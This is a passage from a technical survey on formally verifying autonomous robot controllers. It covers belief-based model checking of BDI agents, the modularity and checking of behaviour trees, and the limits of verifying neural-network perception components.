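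Dennis and colleagues also limit the search by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. The results therefore do not cover cases where a percept changes while the agent is choosing a plan.

### Checking beliefs instead of the world

The main change in this method is in the specification. Dennis and colleagues replace the safety property □¬bad with

□B¬bad,

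where B means "the agent believes". They similarly replace ◊good with ◊B good, so that the agent eventually believes that something good has happened. A checker can evaluate both formulas from the agent's internal state. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues add a rule about intentions: if the agent believes that achieving some goal will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to achieve that goal.

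The position of the negation changes what a formula about beliefs requires. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which corresponds to □¬B bad. A robot with a dead sensor and no beliefs about its surroundings satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad, which requires the robot always to believe that nothing bad is happening. AJPF's specification language applies B only to simple statements without a negation, so an engineer who wants the stronger requirement has to give the good condition its own name, such as "safe".

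With either version, a robot can act correctly on its beliefs and still injure someone because a belief is false. This is a particular concern when a trained network supplies the percepts.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues give several reasons for checking beliefs. One is the lack of an exact model of the world. Another is that proofs about effects depend on conditions that are often hidden in a model's code, whereas a theorem about beliefs can state them openly. This is a good reason to state assumptions, but it does not show that engineers should check only beliefs, because they can also prove results about physical motion under stated assumptions. Dennis and colleagues rely on such a proof in one of their case studies.

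They also compare the agent with a person. We regard someone as acting safely if she competently uses the information she has, even if it turns out to be wrong. Fisher and colleagues add that safety cases for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine that assumption. Engineers can examine it when the pilot is software. However, we also expect a pilot to look out of the window for other aircraft. An agent that never does the equivalent may satisfy every property about acting on its beliefs, so verification may miss the fault unless someone adds a property that requires the agent to check for traffic.

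The comparison with people does provide a source of specifications. Fisher and colleagues translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into formulas and verified a simulated unmanned aircraft against them. Two of the rules can conflict if read literally, because an aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on but must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome. The formula for the aerodrome rule avoids the conflict by applying only to turns made as part of navigation.

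Another argument for the method is that it separates deliberate danger from accidental danger. If the agent never chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe, any accident must come from false or missing beliefs or from a failure elsewhere in the system. That helps engineers decide where to look for a fault. However, the distinction depends on which beliefs the programmer chose to include. For example, if the agent cannot represent that a person is ahead, driving into that person will always count as accidental.

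Fisher and colleagues accept that a full analysis needs a second part, which would establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

### Results from three case studies

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to a search and rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control. The table gives some of their results, all from a laptop with a dual-core 2.8 GHz processor.

| Agent | Property | States | Time |
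|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot, 3 × 3 grid | If it believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
| Rescue robot, 6 × 6 grid | The same | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
| Satellite, no faults | It eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, any thruster may fail | It eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
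| Cruise control, one lane | It accelerates only if it believes that it is safe | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
| Cruise control, several lanes | It changes lane only if it believes that the change is safe | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

The rescue robot searches a grid that contains at most one trapped person, and detects that person only when it is in the same square. Besides the property in the table, AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

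Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions to reach a conclusion about an actual rescue: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human does not move. An automatic theorem prover used these assumptions and the checked property to prove that the robot eventually finds the human on a 3 × 3 grid. If the human can move, the proof fails because the two may keep missing each other.

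The result depends heavily on the assumption about location. The robot does not sense where it is. Its plans update its belief about its location before the wheels even turn. A robot with jammed wheels would still come to believe that it had visited all nine squares, so the property that AJPF checked would still hold. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that handling location this way would be dangerous in practice, and they expect that verifying a more complex example would have exposed the problem.

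A second robot lifts rubble off the person. In one version, it concludes that the person is free once it has moved some rubble, and in another, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The second version is more careful, but less can be proved about it because nobody can prove that the sensors will ever report a clear area. Dennis and colleagues prove only that the robot will eventually intend to free the person or believe that the person is free.

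They also checked the two robots separately, which took 52 states for the searcher and 28 for the lifter. Checking both together took 254 states.

### What model checking found in the satellite program

The satellite is a better test of the method because its programmers did not write the software with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where a program they called a gremlin inserted hardware failures, and on a ground test rig, where people could physically move the satellites off course.

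Model checking still found missing plans. The program did not properly handle a thruster that broke after the agent had abandoned its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster that reported a new fault. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues report another error in a satellite program. If the satellite received a message to move to a new position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to move to two places at once. They found errors of this kind when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always return to its path.

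These errors are the three studies' best evidence for the method. They involve several events in quick succession, which testers can easily fail to try. The studies do not show how many other errors remained, or whether the same effort spent on more testing would have found these errors.

The positive results depend on strong assumptions. The proof that the fault-free satellite eventually believes it is holding its position assumes that every request for a route produces one and that following a route always ends with the satellite believing it has arrived. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the second assumption in reality. Without it, an engineer can still prove that the agent responds properly to trouble. For example, Fisher and colleagues verified that if a satellite notices it has left its path, it eventually intends to return.

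The conclusion also becomes weaker when thrusters can fail, as the table shows. To recover the original conclusion, Dennis and colleagues assumed that changing fuel lines always repairs a thruster and that a broken thruster never forces the agent to give up. Writing these conditions for all three thrusters made the automaton too large to construct in a reasonable time. They therefore allowed only one thruster to fail, so the result does not cover a satellite with two broken thrusters. This check took 2,754 states and about nine minutes.

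The satellites can also fly in formation, with a software agent as leader that assigns positions to four of them. Checking this leader shows that the specification needs as much care as the program. Dennis and colleagues say they verified that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. The formula they print is weaker, because it requires only that a satellite on the left is not in both the middle and the right positions. A satellite assigned to left and middle therefore satisfies it. This may be a misprint, since a neighbouring formula has "or" where this one has "and". If the researchers gave AJPF the printed version, the check could have missed a double assignment.

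The formation results also don't cover corrupted messages or messages from unknown or malicious senders, because the researchers identified each agent's possible incoming messages by reading the other agents' code.

### Joining a proof about beliefs to a proof about motion

For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues built on an existing proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor that cars do not collide if each one follows a rule about distance. Roughly, the rule compares where the car behind would stop if it reacted slowly and braked weakly with where the car ahead would stop if it braked as hard as possible.

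Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that respects this rule while it also pursues goals. The simpler version tries to reach the speed limit. The other version also follows the UK Highway Code by keeping to the left lane and overtaking on the right. The result of the distance calculation reaches the agent as the percept "safe", and AJPF checked

□(A accelerate → B safe),

where A marks an action that the agent takes. "Safe" is a positive belief, so a car with no information about the distance does not accelerate. The researchers did not repeat the analysis of motion. They wanted to show that the added goals and traffic rules did not lead the agent to break the safety rule.

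The formula does not quite match the conditions of the motion proof. In the model that Loos and colleagues analysed, a moving car that is too close must brake, but an agent that held a steady speed while too close would still satisfy the formula. The program contains a plan for braking, and Dennis's later paper reports a check of a related property: once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. But the motion proof also assumes a maximum reaction time, and AJPF's specification language cannot express such limits. For a vehicle convoy, Dennis and her colleagues verified timing with a different model checker and a simplified version of the agent.

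### Ruling out unlikely inputs

Most of the computation in these checks comes from considering every combination of percepts. The single-lane cruise control has four percepts: safe, at the speed limit, driver braking and driver accelerating. These form 16 sets. In the 2014 study, Dennis and colleagues kept the sets in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, and noted that a faulty sensor might produce them.

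If an engineer assumes that braking and accelerating never happen at the same time, 12 sets remain. In Dennis's later paper, this assumption and another, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, reduced one check from 4,906 states to 1,677 and its running time from 32 minutes 17 seconds to 8 minutes 22 seconds.

An assumption can hide a fault. The original program could override a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. After the researchers removed that override, the program failed the check when AJPF tried every combination, but still passed under the new assumptions. They then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. A runtime monitor, generated from the same description of the assumptions, detected the violation and issued a warning. Dennis mentions three possible responses: handing control to a person, entering a safe mode or only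 recording the event.

### The comparison with hybrid automata

The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, which describes decisions and continuous motion together. Each state has equations for how quantities such as speed change while the system is in that state. Conditions specify when the system must leave the state and what values it starts with in the next one. A model checker calculates the range of values the system can reach in each state, then uses that range to find the possible starting values for the following states. The results therefore cover the physical behaviour that a check of beliefs leaves out.

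Dennis and colleagues argue that hybrid automata are poorly suited to complex decisions. The values a system can reach in one state depend on its values when it enters that state, so a checker often has to analyse the whole automaton at once. Widely used tools accept only linear hybrid automata, whose conditions are lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. A logical decision that a programmer sees as one step may need a chain of states, and the checker may split each state into several ranges of values. When engineers use hybrid automata, they also usually verify a model of the software, while AJPF runs the program itself.

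Two tools offer partial remedies. PHAVer can replace part of the system with a simpler description while it checks the rest. KeYmaera, the theorem prover that Loos and colleagues used, can prove results about components separately, but this takes time and skilled users. Dennis and colleagues do not report checking the same agent with both methods, so we cannot tell from their timings how large the advantage is. They describe their method as a complement to hybrid automata, since each simplifies the part of the system that the other examines in detail.

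### Expressive languages and analysable ones

The choice of programming language also affects how hard an agent is to check. BDI programmers face the trade-off that Gat described between RAPs and his more expressive ESL. Gat grouped RAPs with PRS, one of the best-known BDI systems.

Deduction rules are convenient but can slow model checking. The rescue robot's program, for example, uses a rule to deduce that the area is empty if no squares are left to check. When the grid grew from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, the number of states rose by a factor of 3.6, but the running time rose by a factor of 27. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference to the time Gwendolen takes to evaluate such rules.

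In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) respond by restricting the agent. They start from Jason, a BDI language. In every cycle, its interpreter picks one event, then one plan for that event, then one intention whose next action it will carry out. Jason does not fully specify how to make these selections, so a model has to allow for different choices. The model also has to keep track of the events and intentions still waiting.

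The Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) handles all current events in one cycle and carries out the next action of every intention, so it only has to choose between plans that respond to the same event. LISA also stores goals as beliefs, which simplifies the language and the model.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) proves that, under these restrictions, LISA can be modelled as a discrete-time Markov chain if no two plans have the same triggering condition. In such a chain, the current state fixes the probability of each next state. If some plans share a condition, the model is a Markov decision process, which also allows choices between plans. Both results assume that the designer knows the probabilities of percepts and of the outcomes of actions.

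A short program translates the agent into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Izzo and colleagues tried this on a vehicle that searches the sea for mines. The agent had 10 plans, and its Markov chain model had 157,072 states. PRISM took 38 seconds to build the model and about 2 seconds to calculate a 64 per cent probability that the vehicle would complete its mission within 100 steps. A Markov decision process model of the same agent had 270,268 states and took about as long.

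This is much faster than the satellite check, which took over an hour for 16,609 states. But the two checks used different agents, properties and machines, so comparing their times does not isolate the effect of the language. PRISM also checks a translation of the program, so an error in the translator could make the result false for the real program. The 64 per cent figure depends on probabilities that the designer entered, including a 60 per cent chance that human operators would tell the vehicle to continue when it asked for instructions.

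LISA's simplicity has drawbacks. An agent that carries out an action from every intention might try to go left and right at the same time, and Izzo and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calculate the probability of this. Storing goals as beliefs also removes a distinction that inspectors may want, between what the agent was pursuing and what it was only recording.

A fast check also lets the agent call PRISM while it runs and choose the plan most likely to succeed. In Gat's scheme this belongs in the deliberator, since even two seconds is far too long for a feedback controller. Dennis and colleagues have explored a compromise between LISA and AJPF, in which AJPF generates a model from the real program and exports it to a faster checker.

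### Size and practical use

In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher whether BDI agents would remain transparent as they grew. Fisher expected the rules to stay relatively readable, but said that the methods of proof "do not scale so well". He therefore keeps the BDI agent as small as possible. Separate modules handle planning and other complex work, and the agent chooses between the options they produce. This keeps verification feasible, but AJPF then checks a smaller part of the system.

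A check also does not cover plans the agent learns afterwards. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually test new plans against its safety constraints before using them, but leave this to future work.

There is little evidence of use outside research. Fisher told Muehlhauser that engineers in the aerospace and car industries seemed to be adopting designs with a separate decision-maker, but said his information was only anecdotal. Such a design does not need a BDI language, and engineers could adopt it without verifying it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a BDI agent for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. The agent would choose where the rover goes next, and engineers could check those choices with AJPF. The paper describes the design and leaves building the rover's software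 to later work.

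## Modules with fixed interfaces and local changes

Plans in a BDI program can interact in ways that the programmer did not foresee. In a behaviour tree, a part's position determines when it runs, and every part returns its result in the same form, whether it is a single action or a large subtree. This fixed interface lets engineers work out how far the effects of a change can spread. Sometimes they can replace part of a verified agent without verifying the whole agent again.

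### How a behaviour tree runs

Behaviour trees were first used to control characters in computer games and later spread to robotics. A tree runs in steps called ticks. At each tick, a signal passes from the root down to some of the nodes, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or running. The leaves are conditions and actions. A condition returns success if it is true and failure if it is false. An action returns running until it succeeds or fails.

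The inner nodes determine which leaves receive the signal. A sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns failure or running, and returns the same value. It returns success only if every child succeeds. A fallback stops at the first child that returns success or running, and returns failure only if every child fails. For example, the delivery robot might have this tree, with earlier children higher up:

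```
fallback
    sequence
        condition: battery below 10 per cent
        action: recharge
    sequence
        action: drive to the office
        action: release the parcel
```

With the battery at 60 per cent, the condition returns failure, so the upper sequence does too. The fallback moves on to the lower sequence, and the robot drives. If the battery has dropped to 9 per cent by a later tick, the condition returns success and "recharge" returns running. The fallback stops there, so "drive to the office" receives no tick and the robot stops driving towards the office. The programmer did not need to write an instruction to interrupt the drive, because the order of the subtrees gives recharging priority.

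Putting subtrees in the wrong order can keep a robot from finishing its task even if every subtree works. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must pick up a cube and place it at a delivery point. If its tree checks whether it is at the delivery point before checking whether it is holding the cube, the robot drives to the delivery point and then sets off to fetch the cube. As soon as it moves, the location check fails and it turns back, and this repeats indefinitely.

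### Jumps in state machines

A finite state machine is the usual alternative in industry. Each state has an action, and transitions specify which state comes next for each input. A transition can lead from any state to any other. If a robot with ten working states must be able to recharge at any time, the programmer needs ten transitions into the recharging state.

Iovino and colleagues consider an engineer who adds an emergency shutdown to such a robot and later changes its priority relative to recharging. In a tree, she swaps two children of the root, whereas in their state machine she has to edit the code of every state to test for the two events in the new order, and she may miss a state.

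Advocates of behaviour trees compare the transitions in a state machine to the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump to any line. Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1968 that such jumps made programs hard to follow. A subtree is more like a function call, because control returns to the caller with a result. Engineers can also group a machine's states into a hierarchy. However, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022) point out in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* that every state machine already counts as hierarchical, so the hierarchical format does not enforce any structure.

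### What counts as a module

Biggar and colleagues precisely define a module for reactive architectures, which select each action from the current input alone. They first translate the architecture into a graph called a decision structure. Each node has an action, which can be a condition, and each arc has a return value as its label. The graph has one starting node and no cycles, and no node has two outgoing arcs with the same label.

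To select an action, the agent begins at the starting node and follows the arc that matches the value returned there. It continues until it reaches a node with no matching arc, and carries out that node's action. When the input changes, it begins again at the starting node, whereas a state machine continues from its current state. The delivery tree becomes a graph with four arcs:

| From | Return value | To |
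|---|---|---|
| Battery check | Success | Recharge |
| Battery check | Failure | Drive |
| Recharge | Failure | Drive |
| Drive | Success | Release |

A group of nodes is a module if it meets two conditions. First, all arcs into the group go to one entry node. Second, if an arc labelled r leaves the group for a node v, every node in the group must have an arc labelled r that leads either to v or to another node in the group. Where the agent goes when it leaves the module then depends only on the return value, not on which node returned it.

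The battery check and "recharge" form a module, because both lead to "drive" on failure. "Drive" and "release" form another, because both arcs that enter the pair go to "drive". "Recharge" and "drive" do not form a module, because the battery check has an arc to each.

Suppose an engineer gives the battery check a third return value, "critical", with an arc to "release" so that the robot puts the parcel down at once. "Drive" and "release" no longer form a module because the agent can now enter the pair at either node. A proof that the robot releases parcels only at the office would no longer hold. Subsumption allows this kind of interference throughout because a higher layer can replace signals inside a lower one.

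Biggar and colleagues prove that every decision structure has a unique decomposition into modules. Collapsing the largest modules into single nodes, then repeating this inside each module, produces the decomposition. In a plain chain, where every connected stretch is a module, a further rule requires the division that gives the longest chain.

Their algorithm for finding modules tries each node as an entry point and builds a group from it. It goes through the later nodes in order, adding each one whose predecessors are all in the group. It records a module whenever the group's exits lead to exactly one place for each label. This takes time proportional to n²k for n nodes and k labels, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the work.

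The decomposition also gives a measure of how far a design is from being fully modular. The starting point is cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of branching in software, which for a decision structure is

a + s − n + 1,

where a is the number of arcs, n the number of nodes and s the number of nodes with no outgoing arc. The delivery robot's graph has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 + 1 − 4 + 1 = 2. Essential complexity is the highest cyclomatic complexity of any of the small graphs in the decomposition. The delivery robot's decomposition consists of three chains of two nodes, each with a complexity of 1, so its essential complexity is 1. With the shortcut to "release", the graph has no modules apart from single nodes and the whole graph, and its essential complexity is 5 + 1 − 4 + 1 = 3.

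A decision structure has an essential complexity of 1 exactly when it is equivalent to a generalised behaviour tree, which Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) introduced in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*. Such a tree can have any fixed number of return values in place of success and failure, with one type of inner node for each. Essential complexity does not measure whether the agent does the right thing. For example, the tree that makes the agent drive back and forth between the cube and the delivery point also has an essential complexity of 1.

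### Replacing a module without repeating the whole proof

Suppose an engineer wants to replace one module of an agent that meets its specification. Biggar and colleagues first prove that collapsing a module into a single node does not change the agent's behaviour, as long as the node's action does what the module did. Replacing a module is therefore like replacing one action. They also prove, in their main theorem on verification, that every condition under which it is safe to replace an action has an exact counterpart for modules, and vice versa. The theorem applies to any verification method that always gives the same answer for the same agent and specification.

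The theorem doesn't say which conditions are safe, but a separate lemma supplies one. It uses a model of each action, a temporal logic formula that must be true of every run that can follow when the agent selects that action. An action β with model φ_β can replace an action α with model φ_α if two conditions hold:

- φ_β ⊨ φ_α, so the new action guarantees at least as much as the old one.
- For every label on an arc out of the node, β returns that value in exactly the same situations as α.

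To see why this works, let cᵢ describe the situations in which the agent selects action i. The formula for the whole agent is

(c₁ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (cₙ ∧ φₙ).

Because the return values are the same, the agent selects every action in the same situations as before, and each cᵢ stays the same. The stronger guarantee can rule out runs but can't allow new ones. Any specification that followed from the old formula therefore follows from the new one, including any that the engineer has forgotten or never saw.

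For example, an engineer might replace "drive to the office" with a version with a lower top speed. If the old model guaranteed a speed below 1 metre per second and the new one guarantees a speed below 0.8, the new guarantee is stronger. But if the new version returns success two metres before the office, it fails the second condition, because "release the parcel" would start too early.

This is similar to assume-guarantee reasoning. The rest of the agent relies on the old module's guarantee and return conditions, and the engineer checks that the new module provides both. She can check this once and store the new module in a library, because the comparison doesn't depend on the module's position in an agent.

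The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a harmless change may fail it. The engineer can then try a larger module that contains the change. In the worst case, the only such module is the whole agent, and she has to repeat the full verification.

### The solar-powered drone

Biggar and colleagues apply the theory to a simulated design for a solar-powered drone that waits for a goal location, flies there and takes a photograph. They describe the drone's situation with four battery levels, three kinds of weather, three altitudes, three light levels and three true-or-false facts, such as whether the drone is at the goal. These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2³ = 864 combinations. Further rules limit how the situation can change, so that calm weather, for instance, cannot turn into a storm in one step.

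The specification is

□((empty → landed) ∧ (storm → (landed ∨ high))) ∧ ◊photo.

The drone must be on the ground whenever its battery is empty, be on the ground or at high altitude during a storm, and eventually take the photograph.

The action models use one more temporal operator, ○, which means "in the next state". The model for landing is ○landed, plus a statement that landing does not change whether the drone is at the goal. Without that statement, the checker would have to check runs in which landing moved the drone. The "avoid" action, for avoiding bad weather, guarantees that if it is windy or stormy, the drone will be landed or at high altitude in the next state.

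The first design checked the weather, then the battery, then the goal. Spot, a program for working with temporal logic, found a run that breaks the specification:

1. The weather is windy and the battery is low. The weather check comes first, so the agent selects "avoid" and never reaches the battery check.
2. The drone is now at high altitude with an empty battery.

"Avoid" did everything its model specified. The mistake was in the order of the checks, so Biggar and colleagues moved the battery check ahead of the weather check. The new design still failed because the drone landed when its battery ran low and never took off again to take the photograph. The design passed after they added an "ascend" action.

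The result for the photograph depends on the favourable assumptions that the weather eventually becomes and stays calm, the light eventually becomes and stays bright, and somebody eventually supplies a goal. There can be any number of storms before the weather settles.

Next, Biggar and colleagues replaced a module of seven nodes that handled the battery, the weather and the light. They compared only the old and new versions of this module, checking that both returned the same values in the same situations and that the new version's guarantee implied the old version's. They did not have to recheck the part of the agent that flies to the goal and takes photographs.

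They then replaced another module, using a condition that let them ignore some differences in return values. They argue informally that this condition is safe but do not prove it. An engineer who invents such a condition for a real aircraft would need to prove that it is safe, because one unsafe condition could lead engineers to approve many bad replacements.

The decomposition also predicts how far other edits can spread. "Go to the goal" and "ascend" form a module, so changes to these two actions stay within it. If an engineer changes "go to the goal" and "take a photograph" together, the changes stay within the smallest module that contains both, which has five nodes.

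The replacements lowered the essential complexity from 2 to 1, so the final design can be drawn as a generalised behaviour tree with three return values. The lower figure partly reflects how the researchers drew the graph. They included arcs for values that the landing action never returns, because omitting them would raise the measure without changing the agent's behaviour. Biggar and colleagues acknowledge that the replaced modules were not much smaller than the whole agent, so this small example shows that local checking works but not how much computation it saves.

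### Memory, shared variables and other limits

The local replacement theorem covers only agents that select actions without memory, and some ordinary tasks need memory. For example, the delivery robot recharges only when its battery is below 10 per cent, so it leaves the charger at 10 per cent and soon has to return. In *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, Biggar and colleagues describe a similar robot and add a variable to prevent this repeated switching.

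In *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) work out how this limits what behaviour trees can express. They prove that behaviour trees without extra variables can express exactly the reactive behaviours, which are fewer than state machines can express. For example, no such tree can do A until it succeeds and then do B for ever, because it would have to return to A whenever the original input came back.

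A behaviour tree can do anything a state machine can if it has an extra variable to store the number of the machine's current state. Each subtree checks for one number, carries out that state's action and writes the next number. But a reader can no longer tell from the tree's shape which action follows which, and the order of the subtrees has no meaning. Biggar and colleagues suggest that a state machine would be clearer in such cases.

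A sequence node with memory skips the children that have already succeeded and resumes at the one that was running. Trees that contain nodes with memory can express more than reactive trees but less than state machines. The local replacement theorem does not cover these nodes. It also does not cover parallel nodes, which tick several children together, or decorators, which have one child and can change its result in any way the programmer chooses. Serbinowska and Johnson (2022), in *BehaVerify*, found at least three definitions of a parallel node in the literature, so a proof for one software library may not apply to another.

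Many trees also have a blackboard, a shared memory that any node can read and write, so subtrees can affect each other without any visible change in their return values. Iovino and colleagues say this breaks modularity and discourage it. Serbinowska and Johnson accept the drawbacks but support blackboards in their software because they are often useful. If an engineer wants to replace a module that writes to the blackboard, the module's guarantee would have to include every entry that other modules read.

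The proofs also assume that the model of each action is correct. If the model of a new landing action wrongly states that the drone is always on the ground in the next state, the replacement can pass every check and the drone can still run out of power in the air. An inconsistent model is even worse, because a contradiction implies every formula, so the model always passes the comparison of guarantees.

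### Checking whole trees with BehaVerify

Engineers can also recheck a whole behaviour tree after every change if the checker is fast enough. Serbinowska and Johnson's tool, BehaVerify, translates a behaviour tree into a model for the model checker nuXmv. They tried several translations on the tree that controls an underwater robot, BlueROV. Checking the robot's response to an obstacle took 323 seconds with a translation that followed the signal from leaf to leaf. The corresponding check took 1.1 seconds with a translation that calculated the result of a whole tick in one step.

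*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this translation on artificial trees of increasing size. The table compares it, under a five-minute time limit, with a simple translation that takes a separate step for every node visited. The branching-time and linear-time checks use the two kinds of temporal logic introduced earlier.

| Nodes | Branching-time check, one step per tick | Branching-time check, one step per node | Linear-time check, one step per tick | Linear-time check, one step per node |
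|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | Over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Over 5 min | 153.65 s | Over 5 min |

The faster translation doesn't have to record which node is active, so the number of states depends on the tree's variables and choices instead of its nodes. The largest tree had only 8,200 possible states because it had few variables. A more realistic drone tree with just over 30 nodes had about 7 million reachable states, and checking that the drone stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. The number of nodes alone is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to check.

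The drone tree, which Serbinowska and colleagues had recreated from another group's example, contained nodes with memory. When they rewrote it to store the same information on the blackboard, the number of reachable states fell to about 95,000 and the height check took half a second.

Serbinowska and colleagues also found a fault in the recreated version with memory. If the battery is low, the drone starts a navigation step. If the battery then becomes critical, the tree resumes that step and skips the check that should make the drone land. Biggar and colleagues' first design had a similar fault, but there the cause was a weather check that came too early. The original specification for this drone didn't mention the battery, so nobody had used a checker to look for the problem. Serbinowska and colleagues say they found it because each check took little computation, which encouraged them to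 test more properties.

BehaVerify's developers ran these comparisons themselves. In the drone comparison, BT2Fiacre didn't finish the height check in five minutes, but the two tools rely on libraries that define some nodes differently, so the trees weren't identical. BehaVerify also assumes that the surroundings stay the same during a tick. It runs the children of a parallel node one after another, so its results may not apply to a robot that runs them at the same time.

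BehaVerify generates both the model and the robot's Python code from the same file, which reduces the risk that the two differ. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that turns a tree into a formal model. Engineers can check this model in advance and then run the same model on the robot.

BehaVerify can include small trained networks as leaves in a behaviour tree. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The inputs are the positions of the drone and its goal, and BehaVerify listed each network's output for all 10,000 combinations. Both networks avoided every obstacle. One had learned its training data perfectly, and nuXmv verified that it always steered the drone to any goal that was not an obstacle. The other had an accuracy of 99.95 per cent and could leave the drone stuck short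 of its goal. Both networks fit the same place in the tree, but replacing one with the other could change whether the drone reached its goal.

### Whether behaviour trees are easier to modify

The theory shows that some changes to a tree stay local, but not whether people find trees easier to change. Iovino and colleagues come closest to answering that question by comparing two designs for a robot that moves cubes. They used the same low-level skills for both designs and counted the nodes and arcs an engineer must add, remove or replace for each of four modifications.

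| Modification | Behaviour tree | State machine | Hierarchical state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Try a slower, safer route if the usual one fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dock at the end of the task | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The behaviour tree needed fewer edits than the ordinary state machine for only one of the modifications. But the number of edits does not measure how much of the design an engineer has to understand. All eight edits that added recharging to the behaviour tree were at its root, while the state machine needed new transitions from its existing states.

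Iovino and colleagues conclude that behavior trees become easier to maintain than state machines as tasks grow more complex. They estimate that a typical tree with M actions has about 7M − 1 nodes and arcs, while their state machine has about 5M + 4, plus M − 1 for every state that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere. With ten actions, the tree has 69 nodes and arcs. The state machine has 54 if there are no such states and 72 if there are two.

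Iovino and colleagues also find that state machines have an advantage, because an operator who knows the current state can see from its transitions what the robot may do next. In a behavior tree, any tick can move the robot to a different branch, so they expect operators to need more training. Software that highlights the active branch can help.

No published controlled experiment seems to have measured the time engineers take and the errors they make when making the same changes to equivalent behaviour trees and state machines. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) examines models from open-source robotics projects, which can show how developers use the two designs but not which one they would find easier to modify. The claim that behaviour trees are easier to maintain therefore rests on theory, counts from such models and practitioners' reports.

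Those reports are mixed. In *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, Biggar and colleagues quote the game developer Alex Champandard, who says the logic of state machines becomes fragile as it grows. They also cite Anguelov, another writer on game AI, who blames "widespread misuse" of behaviour trees for huge trees that developers can hardly extend without breaking something.

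## Learned components: what can be verified, and what retraining changes

Serbinowska and colleagues could check their small neural networks for drones by listing the output for each of 10,000 possible inputs. Nobody can do this for a network that takes images as input, because there are too many possible images. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. Engineers who want guarantees about an agent that uses such a network have to either verify a narrower claim about the network or describe its errors and analyse the rest of the system.

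### Why a network resists the methods used for programs

A model checker can evaluate the formula □(pedestrian_ahead → ◊braking) for a car if pedestrian_ahead is an entry in a belief store. To verify the network that supplies the entry, an engineer would have to define which images show a pedestrian, and nobody has written such a definition in terms of pixels. Developers give the network labelled examples instead. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) list this lack of formal specifications as one reason networks are hard to analyse, along with their size and sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings.

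An engineer also cannot check a network one part at a time. In a BDI program, she can find the plan that responds to a low battery, but a network has no separate group of weights for detecting pedestrians in the rain. Each weight contributes to the output for many different images, so she cannot isolate one behaviour or change it without risking changes to others.

Testing cannot easily make up for the limits of verification. Sifakis puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour and considers it currently impossible to achieve with AI components. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets that rate, using testing alone, a developer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous operation for one vehicle. A fleet could share the hours, but a retrained network would be a different system, so the testing would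 have to be repeated.

### Robustness proofs for the network alone

One property that an engineer can state without defining a pedestrian is local robustness. It requires that small changes to a particular image x have only a small effect on the output f:

if every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

A verifier can prove that a network has a property for every image in a set by calculating the range of possible outputs for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. If the range for the last layer is narrow enough, the property holds for every image in the set, including those nobody has tested.

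The calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones. If two neurons always output the same value between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. A calculation that treats the two as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. The verifier can narrow the range by splitting the calculation into cases where a neuron's output is zero and where it is positive, but n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, say that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size.

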